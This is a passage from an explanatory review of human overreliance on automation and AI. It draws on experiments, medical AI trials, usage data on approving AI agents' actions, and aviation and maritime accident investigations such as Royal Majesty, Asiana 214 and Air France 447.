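|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other two figures in its column from the total.)

With the aid, the students got about 11 more events right where it was correct and about six fewer right where it was wrong. Their accuracy fell roughly four times as much on each event where the aid was wrong as it rose on each event where it was right, but the aid was right far more often. If the students' habits stayed the same, the aid would be worth having unless it was wrong more than about 20% of the time. That assumes all mistakes are equally serious. If mistakes on the 12 events where the aid failed did more than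 about 1.8 times as much harm as mistakes on the others, the students would have been better off without it.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports the same pattern in an air traffic control task. People with an aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

A randomised trial in Sweden tested AI support in breast cancer screening on about 106,000 women, and Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the usual-procedure group, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between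 screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This trial is much stronger evidence about whether to use AI than the laboratory experiments, because it measured what happened to real patients at the software's actual error rate. Its results give screening programmes a good reason to adopt the software. But the trial compared two ways of organising the work and did not test whether radiologists notice when the software is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software recognises 900 of every 1,000 cancers. Two radiologists without it might find 678 of those 900 and 60 of the other 100, for a total of 738. Radiologists with it might find 765 of the 900 but only 40 of the other 100, for a total of 805. These totals match the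 trial's detection rates, yet the radiologists would have become a third less likely to find a cancer that the software missed.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) analysed data from 50 professionals who had read mammograms with and without an older detection program, and found that it helped some readers and hindered others. The 44 less discriminating readers found a slightly larger share of the relatively easy cancers when they used the program. The six most discriminating readers found a smaller share of the difficult cancers, by 14.5 percentage points. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the use of such tools as a trade-off between benefits to some patients and harm to others.

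If radiologists lose their independent judgement, the hospital may not notice while the software works well. But if a new scanner or a faulty update makes the software miss twice as many cancers, the hospital will be relying on radiologists who have become less likely to find them, a risk that a trial of working software can't measure.

Making people more sceptical would not necessarily help either. *The impact of time pressure*, which reports an experiment on decision aids in the same line of research as Manzey's, found that people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. They overruled good advice as well as accepting bad advice. A radiologist who disagreed with the software more often would find some of the cancers it misses, but might also dismiss some that it correctly marks.

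### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent that edits files, sends messages or spends money often needs its user's approval before it acts. A user who approves a harmful action makes a commission error. If the user switches on automatic approval, the agent acts unless stopped, and the user risks an omission error by failing to stop a harmful action.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

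That may well be right, and it counts against the simple explanation that experienced users stop paying attention. But the two figures are partly connected, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, while someone who has switched on automatic approval has to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent different work, and people who found it unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

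The main limitation of usage data is that they do not include errors nobody noticed. Suppose a user interrupts nine turns in every 100, each time because of a serious error. She caught 90% of the turns with serious errors if there were ten of them, but only 20% if there were 45. Her interruption rate is 9% in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to plant errors themselves or have someone else examine the finished work.

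In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the defects hidden in an agent's code. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Users could take part in planning, in carrying out the steps, or in both. Their involvement could help, but they easily trusted a plan that looked plausible, even when it was wrong.

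Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, propose showing users the results of an agent's work instead of its steps. Their system lists what must change and what must stay the same. If someone asks an agent to postpone a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. A separate program checks fresh screenshots before marking the task as complete. In an experiment, 37 people watched recordings of an agent's work through this interface and through an ordinary chat. They reported more trust and a greater sense of being able to undo mistakes with the new interface, although the agent's actions were the same in both.

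The extra trust may be justified, since the interface gives people better evidence and shows them which actions they can reverse. But the checking program can also be wrong, and a user who sees it mark a task complete has one more reason not to check the calendar herself. Higher trust ratings cannot show whether she would notice that the agent had moved her flight.

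## What happens when a person must take back control

A person who sees that a machine has failed may have to do the machine's job. If the tank operator discovers that her level sensor is stuck, she has to switch off the controller, work out the level from the flow meters and move the outlet valve by hand, perhaps for the first time in two years. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does this. People who have been watching a process instead of controlling it often take over badly, because they have lost awareness of the process and readiness to act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

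### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why automated plants were likely to have this problem. Designers who regard operators as unreliable, she argued, automate what they can and leave operators the rest. The operator's remaining job is to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

Operators lose practice at manual control when automation runs the process, and their skill fades. An operator who was once experienced may therefore take over with only a beginner's skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots. If a tank stands at 66% and the target is 60%, a beginner may open the valve too far, see the level drop to 55%, close the valve too far and send the level back up to 64%. An operator who overshoots like this has trouble telling whether the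 fault or her own corrections are making the level swing.

An operator's understanding of the plant also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

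An operator who must take back control also lacks current knowledge of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to make her first decisions without that preparation. The fault probably also calls for unusual actions, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but she is unlikely to be either.

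Automation can make taking back control harder by hiding a fault until it is serious. If one engine of an aircraft slowly loses power, an autopilot may hold the wings level by applying more and more correction. When it reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilot takes over an aircraft that is about to roll. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing need for correction.

Bainbridge found two further ironies in the operator's role. Operators must check a computer's decisions, even though the computer was installed because it makes those decisions better than they do. The most successful automated systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever practise taking over on the job.

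The argument rests mostly on reasoning, with a few supporting studies, and includes no estimate of how large these losses are. It applies less where a plant can shut down cheaply and safely, since an automatic shutdown is then often better than asking someone to take over. The problem is hardest for processes that nobody can simply stop, such as a flight.

The argument also combines the loss of manual skill with the loss of awareness of what the system is doing, though either can occur without the other. An operator who ran the tank by hand all last week but has just come back from lunch still has the skill and needs a few minutes to check the tank's current state. A trainee who has watched the gauges all morning may know that state but still need weeks of practice to run the tank by hand.

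### Losing awareness

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness in a task where loss of skill was unlikely to affect the results. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey under five arrangements, ranging from deciding alone to leaving everything to an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

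People who had left everything to the system were the least aware of the situation and took the longest to make decisions after it failed. Partial automation did less harm. People who had worked with more automation still knew the basic facts but had a poorer understanding of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. In the same way, a passenger may see every turn on the way to a friend's house and still be unable to drive there alone.

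The participants had no other task, so competition for attention, which explains many missed failures, cannot explain this result. But the measured effect was slower decisions, and a few extra seconds matter much more in a cockpit than in planning a car journey.

Automation evidently does not reduce awareness in every task. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported a follow-up experiment with 30 people in which awareness tended to rise with automation, as did workload. The degree of automation had almost no relation to performance after a failure. Endsley later suggested that automation frees attention, which people may give either to the process or to something else. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't explain why the two experiments' results differ, since neither gave people anything else to do.

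### Losing skill

Pilots lose some skills much faster than others. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. They tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and an experienced copilot carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

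The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact. During arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 2% of their assigned altitudes on autopilot and from 10% when flying by hand, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Seven of the 16 missed the point where they should have broken off the approach, and six did not fly the correct heading afterwards. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

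The researchers also made three instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots.

| | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Consequence | 75% left their assigned altitude | 38% left their assigned heading | 94% triggered the stall warning |

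Almost every pilot noticed each problem, so monitoring in the ordinary sense had not failed. The pilots had trouble working out which instrument to trust and what to do next. During the airspeed failure, half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. All 16 said they had practised conventional navigation extensively in their first training, and none still practised it, so forgetting is a likely explanation. But some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual failures, and those who said their airlines sometimes practised such failures did no better than the rest.

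Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggested that pilots might keep their skills by actively following what the automation does, and that those whose minds drift lose them. But people whose minds wander may make more errors with or without automation.

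Pilots may still need practice even if they retain their handling skills well. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared how 57 Airbus pilots with very different levels of practice and training flew a manual approach and landing. Practice and training made a significant difference. The 747 study had only 16 pilots, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

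Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared performance before and after automation more directly in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

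Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found them in 39 more of those patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is very uncertain.

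The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the analysis could not fully adjust for.

Another reason for caution is that, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved without it. Trials have generally found that such software improves detection, so something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in all the later examinations. Alternatively, the doctors may have become so much worse that the AI made up only half the difference.

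Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the software's marker rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose that skill. If they had only formed a habit, their detection might recover soon after the software was switched off. Researchers could test this by following doctors for several months after removing the AI, and by observing similar clinics that never had it. The study is a good reason to monitor unaided detection, but without those tests it can't reliably show how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

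### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more a machine does, the worse people will cope without it. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect is that a higher degree of automation (more stages or more authority) improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did, treating conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

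For example, an experiment might compare low, medium and high automation. If each step up significantly improved performance, tau is 1. If only high automation differed from the other two, tau is about 0.82. If nothing differed significantly, the meta-analysis counted it as zero. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Direction as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no relation in 3, worse in 1 |
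| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, little or no relation in 3, better in 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, no relation in 4, better in 2 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |

The evidence that automation improves routine performance is fairly strong. The evidence that it reduces people's awareness and their performance after they take over is weaker, because only half of the experiments tested a takeover. The researchers also tested only for effects in the direction they predicted, which gave p-values of about 0.03 for performance after a takeover and 0.05 for awareness. A test for effects in either direction would have doubled these to about 0.06 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

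The figures also don't measure how much harm automation does. A half-second delay and a crash would count equally if both differences were statistically significant. But small experiments often miss real effects, and each missed effect counts as zero, so the figures may understate how consistent the pattern is. Another weakness is that the awareness figure combines direct tests of what people knew with errors from which the researchers inferred a lack of awareness.

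Onnasch and her colleagues proposed that the danger rises sharply when a machine goes beyond gathering and analysing information and selects an action, a choice otherwise left to the person. On the hospital ward, a system that alerts the nurse that her patient's breathing has slowed leaves her to choose what to do, while one that recommends stopping the pump makes that choice for her. Choosing for herself may help the nurse to remember the patient's condition and stay ready to act.

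When they looked only at the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. But only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance, with individual results of −0.82 and −1, and both came from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. Two experiments from one group are a good reason to test the idea further, but they don't establish a general boundary.

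Two other experiments fit the idea that making the decision keeps people engaged, though neither shows how well people take over after the automation stops. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, pilots did worse after wrong commands than after wrong information about the ice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and the pilot either kept the final decision to fire or left it to the computer. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task.

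In the meta-analysis, each step up in automation seemed to add some risk along with its benefit, which gives little support to the hope designers have often had that a medium degree of automation would avoid the trade-off. Where a failed take-over would be serious, the paper recommends that the person keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

### Whether the effect holds among professionals

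The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three experiments used experts. Professionals know their systems better, work in crews and follow procedures, so they might cope better with a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this with licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a whole plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

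Eight crews carried out procedures with a computerised system that did none, some or most of the work. In each scenario, the crew tested a set of pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. Further faults then made that valve a danger to the plant, and the operators had to close another valve to block the leak. Measured awareness rose with automation, and there was no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the fault. These results did not match the lumberjack effect, which predicts that crews with more automation will know less about the situation and handle the fault worse.

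In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment had not tested their prediction, because the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. In the tank example, this would be a jammed outlet valve rather than a broken controller. A support system that keeps working during a fault could well help people deal with it, and more support could help them more.

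They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators had rated how important various plant readings were, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. This is a strong objection to the claim that awareness rose, but it does not support the prediction that awareness would fall, which the experiment may not have tested.

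The reply raised three more points. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. And the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as expected from the lumberjack effect. In response to the point about crew numbers, the nuclear researchers added data from two more scenarios, which raised the estimated statistical power to 94%. They still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They gave the operators' reports less weight because people may dislike unfamiliar automation for other reasons.

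In 2024 the dispute turned to what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experiments had concentrated on machines that suddenly stop working for no apparent reason. They wanted researchers to also study two other kinds of failure. In one, the automation works as designed but gets misleading information from a bad sensor or another system. In the other, users cannot follow what the automation is doing, for example because it switches modes without making this clear.

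Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the stuck valve represented a common kind of automation failure, so she rejected the main objection in the 2020 reply. But she accepted the other objections and thought the study too weak to cast doubt on the lumberjack effect. She also pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded this and said they had begun experiments to test whether they do.

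The nuclear study is evidence against a general lumberjack effect only if the definition of failure includes a stuck valve. If the definition is limited to breakdowns of the support system, the effect does not cover many of the emergencies that operators face. Separate predictions for each kind of failure would be clearer, because more automation might help a crew handle a stuck valve but leave the crew helpless if the procedure system went down.

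Endsley also relied on a collection of 26 automation-related aviation accidents and incidents, and judged that 58% involved people who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. These cases are good evidence that the problem affects experienced professionals outside the laboratory, but they cannot show that it becomes more likely as automation increases, because the collection leaves out all the flights on which pilots took over successfully.

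The other tests with professionals had mixed results, and most were small. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes an earlier nuclear experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The experiment is doubtful evidence about experts because one slide describes the participants as mostly engineers and another lists them as licensed operators. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, air traffic controllers tended to do worse with a faulty aid than by hand, but there was no significant relation between automation and any of the outcomes in the meta-analysis.

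Newer experiments have done little to settle the question for other kinds of failure. When Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on automated driving in 2024, they found only two studies in which a working system failed because of its inputs or its surroundings. Laboratory failures also tend to occur at random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them. Professionals often learn this, which may be one reason they cope better.

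A study of railway signallers shows how such knowledge can help. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers, each with at least five years' experience, in a simulator of their own busy London area. The signallers set every train's route by hand, used a system that sent trains along fixed paths, or used one that chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through each half-hour session, the researchers closed a station platform, a disruption that the most automated system could not be relied on to handle correctly.

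The signallers' average scores for keeping to the timetable were about 75% by hand, 82% with fixed paths and 85% with the most automated system. This supports the lumberjack effect's prediction that more automation improves routine performance. However, the simulator gave only one score for the whole session, so we can't tell how well the signallers did during the disruption. Balfe and colleagues also did not measure the signallers' awareness.

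The study measured workload on a nine-point scale. When the platform closed, workload rose from 1.8 to 3.7 with the most automated system and from 4.4 to 5.5 when signallers were working by hand. Taking over part of the job therefore increased workload more for those with more automation, but they still found the work easier than those who had been doing everything themselves did.

The signallers took back control only of the trains near the closed platform, while the system went on routing trains in the rest of the area. They also placed electronic reminders on parts of the track, which stopped the system from sending trains there. These reminders are meant as a safety precaution, but signallers commonly use them to make the automation do what they want.

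## Overreliance in aircraft and ships

Few experiments on automation failure have used professional crews, but accident investigators have reconstructed some real failures in detail. A ship grounding in 1995 and two airliner crashes in 2009 and 2013 have become standard examples of overreliance. However, only the ship's officers clearly fit the usual description of people who stop checking a machine they trust.

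### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the causes in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

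The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had worked loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot.

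According to the ship's log, the fault began at 12:52 on 9 June, cleared for less than three minutes and returned permanently at 13:11. The ship grounded at 22:25 the next day, about 33 and a half hours after the fault began. The NTSB wrote that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the whole voyage.

The autopilot should have warned the officers. It did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. However, once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed however wrong they both were. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because its designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing.

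The receiver also chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, and the installer had not connected an external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all said they had not seen them, even though they read coordinates from the same small screen every hour to plot the ship's position on a chart. The master required this plotting as a check, but copying GPS positions onto paper could not reveal an error in the GPS. Comparing them with the ship's Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from land, would have revealed the error.

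The officers expected a more obvious failure because, on earlier voyages, the radar map had usually jumped about and the loud alarm had sounded when something blocked the GPS signal. The NTSB thought they had come to rely on that alarm, and that more than three years of good service had made a second source of position seem unnecessary.

On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target just where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm was still set to zero, the harbour setting. Set to the usual three metres, it might have sounded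 up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as a probable cause, along with poor training by the cruise line, faults in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The finding of overreliance is well supported, because good practice at sea required two independent sources of position and the officers were using one. The second officer's false report to the master was a separate failing that removed the ship's best remaining check.

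### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft had an autothrottle, which can adjust engine thrust to hold a speed the pilots select. The aircraft was too high on the approach, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not move the levers or control speed.

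Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator, wrote that the automation "worked exactly as designed". But the three pilots in the cockpit each told investigators they had believed the autothrottle should engage by itself and maintain the approach speed.

The crew came close to restoring speed control unintentionally. When the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors (steering displays) are off, the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed. Crews had an informal habit, not mentioned in the 777 manuals, of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on. According to the NTSB investigators' presentation, this crew's two flight directors were never off at the same moment.

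The pilots could have seen the problem on the airspeed display. The aircraft passed through the correct approach path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet a minute with its engines at idle, and nobody made the usual callouts at that height. The monitoring pilot said "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots instead of the intended 137. He then added thrust, but too late to avoid the seawall.

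According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, the pilot flying had only 33 hours in the 777, and the monitoring pilot had just qualified as an instructor. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the pilot flying had never before attempted a visual approach in a 777 without an electronic glideslope to guide the descent, except in a simulator. Both pilots were therefore busy with unfamiliar tasks when they most needed to watch the speed.

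The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), the airline argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain a proper speed even in HOLD mode.

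The investigators disagreed about how unusual the crew's misunderstanding was. AIN reported that board member Robert Sumwalt had heard from other 777 operators that pilots did not understand HOLD well. Cox replied that Boeing's wide-body aircraft had used the same logic since the early 1980s. That record is weak evidence that pilots understood the mode, since a crew that watches its airspeed can land safely without understanding HOLD. According to AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'*, board members also seemed to differ on how far the remedies should go, but they recommended a review of how regulators had certified the 777's automation.

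### Mode confusion

The Asiana pilots' mistake about the autothrottle is an example of mode confusion, in which a crew misjudges what the automation is set to do. Automation behaves differently in different modes, and a mode can change as a side effect of another action, such as pulling back the thrust levers. A pilot who misses the change expects the automation to behave as it would in the old mode.

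Mode confusion differs from complacency because a pilot who checks often can still suffer from it. Suppose a pilot looks at the word HOLD every ten seconds and wrongly takes it to mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed. She needs better training or a clearer label, because looking every five seconds will not correct her. The Royal Majesty's receiver had also changed mode, but its officers, by contrast, knew what "DR" meant and would have understood the danger if they had taken in those letters.

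Mode confusion and poor monitoring can occur together, as they did on Asiana 214. The pilots misunderstood the autothrottle and also failed to watch the airspeed, which they did understand. Mode confusion may have reduced their checking, because someone who believes a machine is controlling the speed has less reason to look at it. An investigator can separate the two problems by asking the crew what they expected the machine to do next and, if the data exist, checking where they looked. Eye-tracking can provide these data in a simulator, but airliners do not normally record where pilots look.

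### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Searchers took almost two years to find its flight recorders. The French investigation authority, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.)

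The captain was on his scheduled rest, and the less experienced of the two copilots was flying. The copilot immediately took manual control and pulled the nose up. The BEA's simulation showed that if he had not touched the controls, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to one side, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. Instead, the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.

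| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
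| 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and its design made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that triggered the warning as invalid, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

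The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling, but it could not establish what they believed instead. The pilot flying may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, since pilots learn to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall. His steering display may also have misled him, because its guidance bars disappeared and reappeared several times and sometimes indicated a climb.

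The crew knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, so calling this accident overreliance is misleading if it suggests that they went on trusting a failed autopilot. The BEA suggested that the other copilot might have dismissed an early, brief stall warning because he thought the computers were still protecting the aircraft. But he announced the change to alternate law about six seconds later, so that belief cannot easily explain why he ignored the continuous warning half a minute afterwards.

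The crew struggled most with taking back control. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in a simulator, when they knew the warning was coming. Casner and colleagues later tested airline pilots, who also coped badly with a false airspeed reading.

### The 737 MAX accidents as a contrast

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, so the system repeatedly pushed the nose down.

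Boeing had not described MCAS in its pilot manuals, so the Lion Air crew could not have trusted it too much. The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had issued instructions after the first crash. They switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as instructed, but could not turn the manual wheel at the speed they were flying. They later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

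Boeing's safety assessment wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement of the tail and correct it. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alerts that a false sensor reading would set off at the same time, so the pilots in those tests had a simpler problem than either accident crew. American investigators later argued that the Ethiopian accident report should have said more about the crew's control of their speed. That criticism is reasonable, but poor speed control is not a form of overtrust in MCAS.

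The BEA had already described a similar weakness after Air France 447. It wrote that safety assessments that rely on crew action always assume the crew will first control the flight path and then rapidly diagnose the fault. A badly startled crew may do neither. In terms of the safety case described earlier, the designers had counted the crew as a separate barrier without measuring how often it would work.

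### Changes to rules and training

Two months after the Asiana crash, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, made up of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, published a report on how crews manage an aircraft's flight path. The group found weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, their awareness of which mode the automation was in, and their readiness to step in when it was doing something unexpected. It also found that pilots routinely deal with risks that would otherwise threaten the flight, and that aviation is designed to rely on them to do so. A policy that treats pilots only as a source of error would therefore leave out much of what they do.

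The FAA has responded with advice and binding rules. In January 2013 it urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. A rule it issued that November required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, and gave them until March 2019 to comply. These are close to the skills that the Air France crew lacked. In November 2022 the FAA published a fuller advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*, which recommends that airlines set policies for manual flying and train pilots to monitor the flight path. Airlines do not have to follow the circular, so the amount of hand-flying that pilots do on ordinary flights is still largely up to their airlines.

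In Europe, manufacturers and regulators have considered reducing the number of pilots at the controls. Under one proposal, a long-haul flight would carry two pilots, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study in 2025 which concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The concerns included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

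Air France 447 shows how little time a resting pilot may have. The captain was back in the cockpit less than 100 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft was already in a deep stall. But the accident does not clearly support keeping two pilots at the controls, because neither of the two pilots there identified the stall. A second pilot is a useful check only if she can see what the other is doing, and the BEA noted that neither A330 pilot can easily observe how the other is moving the small side-mounted control stick.

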